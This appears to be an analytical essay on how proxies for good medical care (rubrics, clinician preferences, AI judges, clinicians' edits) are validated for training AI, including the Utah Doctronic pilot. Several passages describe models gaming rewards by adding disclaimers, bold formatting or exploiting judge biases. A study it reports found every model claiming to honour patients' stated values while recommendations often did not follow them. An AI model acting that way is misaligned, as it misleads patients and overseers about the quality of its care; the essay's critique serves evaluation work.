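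Zheng and colleagues used the physicians' average to set a threshold. An answer that meets nine or fewer of the 30 criteria gets no credit, and each criterion beyond the ninth adds 1/21 of full credit. The threshold prevents a model from collecting credit for scattered points. But the physicians' median was nine, so at least half of their own answers would have scored zero.

The models met 60% of general criteria, such as communication and disclaimers, but only 39% of criteria about the clinical content of the case. A developer who uses rubrics as a reward should track the two kinds separately, because a model could raise its total score by adding disclaimers while its treatment advice stays the same.

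### Why clinicians prefer one answer to another

Physicians can rank answers without listing criteria, but a ranking alone doesn't show what they were responding to. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a website where clinicians ask their own medical questions and choose between answers from two unnamed models. The site collected 1,571 preferences from March to November 2025. Clinicians gave a reason for only 153 of these, and a language model sorted the reasons into categories.

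About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, about a fifth concerned accuracy, and about 10% concerned references. Clear presentation ranked below accuracy, although the paper's abstract suggests the reverse. Clinicians do notice errors, and one comment that reads like a pathologist's identifies which feature of a brain cell a model had invented. But a preference for more detail is hard to interpret, because the detail may be what the clinician needed or only a sign of effort.

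Preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, against 3,804 for the others. Length had no clear effect once Wu and colleagues accounted for the model and other features of style, but bold text did. They estimate that clinicians would choose an answer with one standard deviation more bold text over an otherwise equal one about 65% of the time. Adjusting for style changed the models' overall ratings only slightly, so this preference is a small problem for ranking models. It is a bigger concern for training them, because a model can learn to use bold text much faster than it can learn medicine.

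Formatting may have influenced clinicians because they spent little time on each pair of answers. Two answers of typical length contain roughly 1,350 words, which take more than five minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The median time spent on a pair was 55 seconds, and only about one clinician in ten took more than five and a half minutes, so most must have skimmed. An expert can often find the crucial sentence quickly, but someone who skims is more likely to miss a wrong dose late in a long answer.

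Presentation sometimes matters to the quality of an answer. When clinicians asked for help explaining something to patients, 60% of the reasons they gave for their preferences concerned clarity, which is much of what makes an explanation good. But for a question about a drug dose, a preference for clarity could reward a well-formatted mistake. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour persuasive but incorrect answers. Developers could test for this by giving clinicians pairs of answers in which the better-looking one contains a known error.

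### AI judges in place of physicians

Training with rubrics can require millions of verdicts, far more than physicians could supply, so developers use language models as judges. Whether such a judge is a good substitute depends on how closely it agrees with physicians and on what it gets wrong.

Bedi and colleagues used a jury of three language models to rate written answers in MedHELM, a collection of 35 medical benchmarks. They compared the jury's ratings with clinicians' on 56 examples using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when their ratings are unrelated.

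| Examples | Jury and clinicians | Clinicians with one another |
|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 31 visit notes | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 25 answers to health questions | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The paper describes the jury's agreement as good, but by a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.5 is poor. With only 56 examples in total, the true overall figure could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.69. The jury did worse than clinicians on visit notes, where even a simple count of overlapping words agreed with clinicians more closely (0.45) than the jury did.

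Agreeing with clinicians as well as they agree with one another is also a weak test of a judge. Each clinician's ratings contain random error, so even a judge that exactly reproduced what clinicians' ratings have in common would not match any one clinician perfectly. If two clinicians' ratings correlate at 0.43, that ideal judge would correlate with each of them at $\sqrt{0.43}$, or about 0.66. A judge with no random error that reaches only 0.47 has a correlation of 0.47/0.66, or about 0.72, with the clinicians' shared judgement. (This treats the figures in the table as ordinary correlations, which is only roughly right.) The remaining difference would be systematic, such as higher scores for longer answers, and a model trained on the judge's scores would learn to exploit it.

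Zheng and colleagues had far more data, with 82,500 verdicts from each of two groups of physicians. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. Agreement averaged 0.77 between the two groups and 0.76 between GPT-5.1 and the physicians. But GPT-5.1 judged 37% of the criteria to be met, while the two groups judged 51% and 54% to be met. A model can therefore agree with physicians about as well as they agree with each other and still be much stricter.

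A smaller judge trained on physicians' verdicts reached 0.83. Its training data included no answers from the models in the test, but the verdicts appear to have been about the same 250 cases. The judge may have learned how these physicians interpret these particular criteria, so it might do less well on new cases.

Agreement also depends on what the judge is assessing. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, tuned an AI judge of second opinions to match six physicians' ratings on difficult published cases. On a scale from 0 to 3, its average error was 0.50 for the treatment plan but 1.67 for the quality of the final conclusion. Giving every conclusion 1.5 without reading it would produce an error of at most 1.5. (The comparison is inexact because the error measure includes a penalty, apparently for failing to give a usable score.)

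Bokov and colleagues also cite two studies from July 2026 that are unfavourable to AI judges. Shi and colleagues found that more than 400 physicians' ratings of real cases differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. Williams and colleagues compared five AI judges with clinicians on 11 criteria, and even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of them. Combining the judges into a jury helped little, which is a reason to doubt that MedHELM's approach would work as well elsewhere.

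A developer should therefore check an AI judge against physicians separately on each criterion. The judge may be reliable enough to decide whether a reply tells the patient to seek help for a swollen eye. Judging whether the reply reached the right conclusion is harder, and the evidence so far suggests that physicians still need to do it.

### Judging without a patient

Physicians who rate records avoid some of the distortions of a working day, but they have less information than the physicians who saw the patients. In the earlier example of 100 matching visits for sinus pain, physicians prescribed 60 antibiotics, and 30 of the patients who got one did not need it. If raters read the same records and sensibly recommended waiting in all 100 cases, they would avoid those 30 unnecessary prescriptions but withhold the drug from the 30 patients who did need it. Both groups would make 30 mistakes.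 The physicians treated too many people because of habit and haste, while the raters would treat too few because they can't examine anyone or hear about an earlier eye infection.

Raters also don't live with the consequences of their recommendations. A rater can favour a long conversation about antibiotics without having to fit it into a Friday evening clinic or take the patient's call on Sunday when the pain is worse. This frees her to recommend what she thinks is right, but it also makes it easy to support a standard that she would abandon in her own clinic for good reasons, such as when a patient is too worried to take in more advice. Her ratings express stated values, which are good evidence of her endorsed values only if she would stand by them when she had to act on them.

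Mistakes are harder to correct when raters don't see what happens to patients afterward. A physician whose instructions confuse a patient may find out when the patient returns and explain things differently next time, but a rater who prefers confusing instructions can go on preferring them for thousands of answers. When physicians in ClinAlign disagreed about a rubric, they revised it until both accepted it, but they couldn't learn from a patient's experience that they were both wrong.

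Developers could restore some of the missing context by giving raters the full chart as it stood at the time and letting them question the clinician who saw the patient. They could also ask clinicians to review a few of their own visits soon afterwards, when they still remember the details but have no patients waiting. Such reviews would cost far more than $2.16 each, so developers might use them to check a sample of the cheaper ratings, particularly where raters and working clinicians disagree.

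## Who should validate the proxy

The validator is the person or body that decides whether a proxy is good enough to train or judge a model by. The job calls for four qualities:

- Knowledge of the care, enough to recognise when it goes wrong.
- Independence from the clinicians who made the records and from the company that sells the model, since both gain if the records pass.
- Standing, which is a legitimate claim to speak for the people the model will affect.
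- Accountability, so that approving a bad proxy costs the validator something.

The table rates nine candidates. The ratings are judgements, and they would vary with the proxy and the country.

| Candidate | Knowledge of the care | Independence | Standing | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating clinician | Best on the particular patient | Low (made the record) | Some, through a duty to the patient | Licence and courts, for own patients |
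| Outside physician panel | Good on medicine, poor on the patient | Good, unless the developer pays | Limited | Little |
| Nurses, pharmacists and others | Good on the care they give | Moderate | Limited | Licence, for own work |
| Patients | Good on aims and results, poor on alternatives | Good | Best | Little, but they bear the harm |
| Hospital | Good access to records and outcomes | Low (bought the tool) | Some | Courts and accreditors |
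| Developer | Good on the model, poor on the care | None | None | Contracts and lawsuits |
| Payer | Good on cost and later treatment | Low (gains from cheaper care) | Some | Contracts and regulators |
| Professional body | Good | Mixed (represents clinicians) | For the profession | Mainly to members |
| Regulator | Depends on its advisers | Good, if sellers don't influence it | Good | Legislature and courts |

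No candidate does well in every column. The developer should clearly not have the final say, but it is hard to leave out because it often holds the only copies of the drafts that clinicians edited.

The treating clinician is better placed to supply facts about a case than to judge her own orders. She may be the only person who knows about the man's earlier eye infection, but she is not an independent judge of her own work. Legal risk also pushes her towards usual practice. Richard Anderson, who runs a malpractice insurer, explains in Littrell's *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (2026) that a doctor who follows unusual AI advice has violated the standard of care if the patient does badly, and is neither sued nor rewarded if the patient does well. A clinician may therefore reject good advice because it is unusual, and her rejection will look as if she corrected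 a mistake.

### Divided interests

Wachter (2026), in *Healthcare's Alignment Problem*, argues that conflicts between people are a bigger alignment problem for health care than rogue machines. Patients, clinicians, health systems, payers, manufacturers and governments often want different things, and he thinks payment by insurers has widened these differences. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who has their own interests. *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) likewise treats whom medical AI tools work for as a huge question.

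These interests affect the choice of proxy. The man with sinus pain wants to feel better. A clinic that earns a fee for each visit might favour a model that brings him back for a check, while his insurer might favour one that settles the matter by message. The company that sells the drafting tool wants clinicians to send its drafts unchanged. Each could sincerely propose a plausible measure of good care, such as completed follow-up, lower cost or fewer edits. The health systems that used cost as a proxy for need weren't trying to deprive Black patients of help.

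Keeping the developer from validating its own product isn't enough, because other validators also have something at stake. A hospital might save money by using the tool, and a medical society's members might lose work to it. Since no validator is free of interests, it is more practical to combine validators whose interests differ. An insurer and a patient are unlikely to overlook the same fault, for much the same reason that two measures with unrelated distortions work better together than either does alone.

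### The argument for physicians alone

On 29 September 2026, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI can give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". The next day, the American Medical Association and five specialty societies responded to such claims without naming anyone. According to Littrell, they wrote that these claims diminish physicians' expertise and could undermine patients' trust. They added that physicians ask questions, understand each patient's needs and circumstances, exercise judgement and take responsibility.

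The societies were defending physicians' role in treatment and did not propose a way to validate training data. But their description of physicians supplies most of an argument for letting physicians do it alone:

1. Whoever validates a proxy for good care must be able to recognise good care.
2. Physicians recognise it better than anyone else, because of their training and their experience with patients.
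3. Physicians take responsibility for care, so they have a strong reason to judge it carefully.
4. Other people's judgements would add more error than information.
5. So physicians alone should validate the proxy.

The first premise is hard to deny. The second holds for much of medicine, since few patients could spot a wrong dose of a heart drug or a missed sign of meningitis. But if good care has to fit the patient's aims, a physician also needs to know those aims, which medical training doesn't teach.

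It also matters which physicians the validator asks. In Harvard Gazette's *The bulk of the benefit and the threat is actually humans* (2026), Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School describes a case that his Human Values Project gave to doctors around the world. A woman with severe anorexia has worrying blood results and refuses to eat, but promises to eat tomorrow. Doctors split evenly on whether to feed her by tube against her will. Across the project's cases, American doctors gave much more weight to patients' autonomy than doctors in East Asia, South America and Central Europe did. Kohane suggests that this may come from their education or from fear of lawsuits. A panel recruited in Boston could approve a proxy that a panel in Seoul would reject, and the Boston panel's judgment would have some authority if the difference came from education, but none if it came from fear of lawsuits.

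The third premise mistakenly equates responsibility for patients with responsibility for data. A physician answers to courts and a licensing board for the patients she treats, but if she earns $24 an hour approving rubrics, she will probably never hear from anyone harmed by a model trained on those rubrics.

Validators can divide the work. Patients can judge whether a reply answered their question, pharmacists can check the dose, and nurses, who answer many of these messages themselves, can judge whether the follow-up plan would work. The fourth premise would be reasonable if every validator had to vote on every question, because a patient might well rate a reply highly for offering an unnecessary antibiotic.

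Physicians' approval also becomes a worse test as models improve. Littrell cites a September 2026 paper in which the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla conclude that AI alone is likely to do better at medicine's cognitive tasks than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, objected that some of the studies they reviewed were simulations. But if Emanuel and Khosla are right about even a few tasks, a model that outperforms physicians on them must sometimes disagree with physicians, and physicians working alone might mark down its correct answers.

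### What patients can add

Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) showed how a proxy that experts trust can miss something patients know. Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than other patients whose X-rays radiologists graded the same. Pierson and colleagues trained a model to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays, rather than assume that the extra pain came from something outside the knee, such as stress. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* treats the work as a case study in using an algorithm to remedy a disparity, whereas earlier research had mostly looked for bias in algorithms.

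The data came from people aged 45 to 79 who had knee arthritis or a high risk of it. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* reports that the researchers trained the model on 2,877 of them and tested it on another 1,295. Radiologists' grades of severity accounted for about 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the model's predictions accounted for about 43%. If Black patients reported 10 points more pain on average, the gap would be about 9 points among patients with the same grade and under 6 among patients with the same prediction.

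Much of the missing explanation was therefore visible in the X-rays, but the grades didn't capture it. Radiologists who agreed perfectly on every grade would have approved the grades, and only the patients' reports revealed the omission. However, computer models can sometimes infer a patient's race from an X-ray, which could account for some of the improvement. Predicting pain better also doesn't show that surgery would relieve it.

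Physicians can also misjudge what patients want. Albert Mulley, Chris Trimble and Glyn Elwyn (2012) call this a misdiagnosis of preferences, and think it deserves the same attention as a misdiagnosis of disease. In one comparison they cite, doctors believed 71% of women with breast cancer would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% of the patients did. A panel of those doctors could have unanimously approved a rubric that rewarded keeping the breast.

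*The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a retired teacher who was frightened because an AI symptom checker had favoured an invasive heart procedure. The teacher mainly wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren. Medication and monitoring suited those aims better and had good evidence behind them. The article, written by physicians the teacher consulted, concludes that AI cannot address what matters most to a patient. That goes too far, because software can ask patients what matters to them, though it is harder to establish whether it acts on their answers.

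Patients are also imperfect validators. Those who volunteer for panels tend to be healthier and have more free time than those who don't, and a man with sinus pain has no special insight into what a violinist with colon cancer would give up to live longer. Patients' credibility as validators therefore depends on recruiting people who resemble those the model will serve, including people who rarely complain or who speak another language.

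### Whether models act on patients' wishes

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested four language models on two cases from notes about patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. One patient was on chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each model received each case 13 times, once with no stated preference and 12 times with a sentence from the patient expressing one, such as a wish to put quality of life ahead of length of life, for a total of 104 trials.

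Each model recommended a treatment and scored how aggressive its recommendation was, from 1 to 5. If $a_0$ is the score with no stated preference and $a_v$ is the score after the patient states one, the sensitivity index is:

$$\frac{|a_v - a_0|}{4}$$

The largest possible change on the scale is four points, so an index of 0.25 means the score moved by one point. For eight of the 12 statements, Basu also predicted whether the score should go up or down.

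| Model | Score with no stated preference | Average sensitivity index | Moved in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 63% |

(Basu's text describes these shifts as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but the index gives 13% to 27%. The lower figures appear to come from dividing by four twice.)

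The experiment was a small pilot with two cases and one run per condition. The models graded their own recommendations, so a model could have changed its advice without changing its score. It's also unclear how far the scores should move. A patient with chest discomfort who prefers natural remedies may still need an electrocardiogram, and a model would be right to keep recommending one. The direction of the change is more informative than its size, and three of the four models fell short on direction.

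In every trial where the patient had stated any values, the model's response included a claim to have taken them into account. A rubric that awards points for mentioning the patient's wishes would therefore have given all four models full marks. A validator can test this better by changing the patient's wishes and checking whether the recommendation changes too, as Chandak and colleagues also did in their audit.

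Basu wanted the data for "Values In the Model" labels, a disclosure scheme that participants at the RAISE symposium on responsible AI in health care had proposed, modelled on food nutrition labels. A label would describe a model's default leanings and distinguish values about sharing resources from values about the care of individuals. It would need separate entries for different kinds of care, since GPT-5.2 scored 4.0 on the heart case and 3.0 on the cancer case when given no preference.

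A label could help a hospital choose a model whose defaults suit its patients. It would help the patients less, because they usually can't choose the hospital's software. A developer that filled in its own label would also be validating its own model. The symposium's participants concluded that no existing organisation has the combined expertise in AI, medicine and ethics to look after the labels. No existing organisation has the combined expertise to validate a proxy either.

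### Current rules

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. According to The Progressive's *The AI Race is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), the FDA has developed guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifespan and has finalised guidance on changes that manufacturers plan in advance. But Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, says in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) that federal regulators never review the vast majority of medical AI.

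Hospitals do much of the remaining checking. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued recommendations that leave most of the work to individual facilities. Local checks are useful because the same tool can perform differently in different hospitals. But Cohen notes that evaluation can be too expensive for some hospitals. A small rural hospital is unlikely to find out whether the vendor of its AI scribe trained it on edits that clinicians made in a rush.

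The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing construct validity. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 10 will require developers to state what they assume their data measure and represent. A developer that trains on antibiotic orders would have to state its assumption that the orders represent patients' need for antibiotics, which gives outsiders a claim to test. Medical software falls in the high-risk category if European device law already requires an outside body to certify it, so a scribe that only drafts notes may not be covered.

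### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Since January 2026, software from Doctronic has handled requests in Utah to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, under an agreement that suspends some state rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of physician review. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. Then they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

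Agreement with physicians was the main clinical test for the first phase, though not the only safeguard. Doctronic's regulatory mitigation agreement lists it as a benchmark, along with the share of eligible requests the software approves and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy. The list sets no pass mark. Doctronic must also report complaints and any harm it learns of, and it rates the risk of each disagreement with a physician. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious incidents and no disagreements rated above "minor-to-moderate risk".

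The best-known figure is Doctronic's statement, reported by Fortune (2026), that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. This is the share of matching treatment plans in a study of 500 urgent-care visits, none of which tested the renewal pilot. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. In the same study, the software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases.

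Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When it declined to renew, physicians agreed 69% of the time and called the rest overly cautious. Overall agreement was about 85% (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69).

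The pilot's report also gives a more flattering figure of 97%, the share of cases in which at least one physician considered the renewal appropriate. A second physician reviewed a case only when the first wanted more information before approving the renewal. If a second physician had also reviewed the approvals and objected to 5% of them, only about 86% of the renewals would have had two physicians' support.

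Even a high agreement rate would leave several gaps:

- The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent review.
- They judged each renewal from the information the software had gathered. If it failed to ask about dizziness, they might not know that the patient had fainted.
- Agreement counts every mismatch equally. Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, said that the company could tune the system to approve more, given how many refusals physicians found too cautious. That could raise the agreement rate, but a needless referral costs the patient some time, while a wrong renewal could put him in hospital.
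- Rare harms are easy to miss. If one renewal in 200 were seriously wrong, a phase with 250 patients and one renewal each would include no such case about 29% of the time.

The comparison with physicians also makes usual practice the standard. Doctronic observes in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without clinical contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighed the benefits of requiring access to patients' existing health records against the information clinicians routinely have when they renew. Comparing the software with usual practice is a fair way to decide whether it makes patients worse off than they are now, but it can't show that renewal by either software or clinicians is good care.

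In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the agreement only after the system was live, and urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) invited the board to help review the data, "specifically looking at AI-to-physician concordance rates and escalation metrics".

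In June the American College of Physicians (2026) objected that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the tool misses significant problems, contributes to medication errors or treats underserved groups differently. The college has an interest in its members keeping control of prescribing, but that doesn't weaken its point about the evidence.

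Utah has since moved towards outside validation. In October it announced three more clinical pilots and a network of independent evaluators, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. One of the companies, Nolla Health, uses AI to prescribe acne creams and gels. It met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). This answers much of the complaint about independence. Patients still have a small role in validation. Under the Doctronic agreement they can complain or ask for a physician, but surveys don't start until the third phase, and they measure satisfaction rather than whether a drug still suits the person taking it.

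### A validation procedure

The procedure below draws on the evidence about proxies and validators, but it is not an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It gives each party the work it does well. The developer supplies the data, an outside body chooses the reviewers and runs the tests, clinicians and patients judge different parts of the care, and a regulator or accreditor decides whether the proxy passes. For a low-risk use, such as ordering the headings in a note, a hospital could run a shorter version itself.

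Suppose a developer wants to train a model on clinicians' edits to draft replies about sinus pain.

1. **State the use.** The developer writes down what the model will do, what the edits are supposed to represent and how much error would rule them out, before anyone sees results. If the claim is that edited replies give better advice, evidence that they have a better tone doesn't count.
2. **Sample the records.** The outside body draws drafts at random, including those that clinicians left unchanged or discarded, and takes extra ones from small groups of patients. A random sample of 400 edits can estimate the share that improve the advice to within about five percentage points either way. Rare, dangerous errors need a larger sample or a deliberate search.
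3. **Review blind to the author.** Reviewers see the draft and the edited reply in random order, without knowing which is which or how the patient fared. Each judges alone before any discussion. Suppose they prefer the original draft in 80 of the 400 cases. The treating clinicians then explain what they knew that wasn't in the chart. If they can supply a relevant fact in 30 cases, 50 edits still look like mistakes. With three reviewers and ten minutes per case, this step takes 200 hours, which is affordable for a company planning to train on millions of edits.
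4. **Add patients' accounts and outcomes.** Someone independent of the clinic asks patients whether they understood the reply, whether it addressed what worried them and what happened next. Researchers check for return visits and complications. They also look for patients who never answered, since the worst replies may have sent them elsewhere.
5. **Test under varied workload.** The evaluators compare edits from busy and quiet sessions for similar patients, or ask clinicians to edit the same kinds of drafts with and without a queue. If clinicians delete the advice about waiting mainly when they are behind schedule, the developer leaves those deletions out of training.
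6. **Publish disagreement.** The results show separately how physicians, nurses and patients judged the replies, and how the answers differed between regions and groups of patients. If physicians approve 90% of the edited replies and patients approve 60%, an average of 75% conceals the most important finding.
7. **Repeat after deployment.** Clinicians may read less carefully once they get used to the drafts, and a new guideline can make last year's edits wrong. The outside body therefore draws a fresh sample at fixed intervals and whenever the developer changes the model. It also plants a few known errors in a simulated inbox to see whether clinicians still catch them. The regulator or accreditor needs the power to withdraw approval, because a developer with a popular product has little reason to do so itself.
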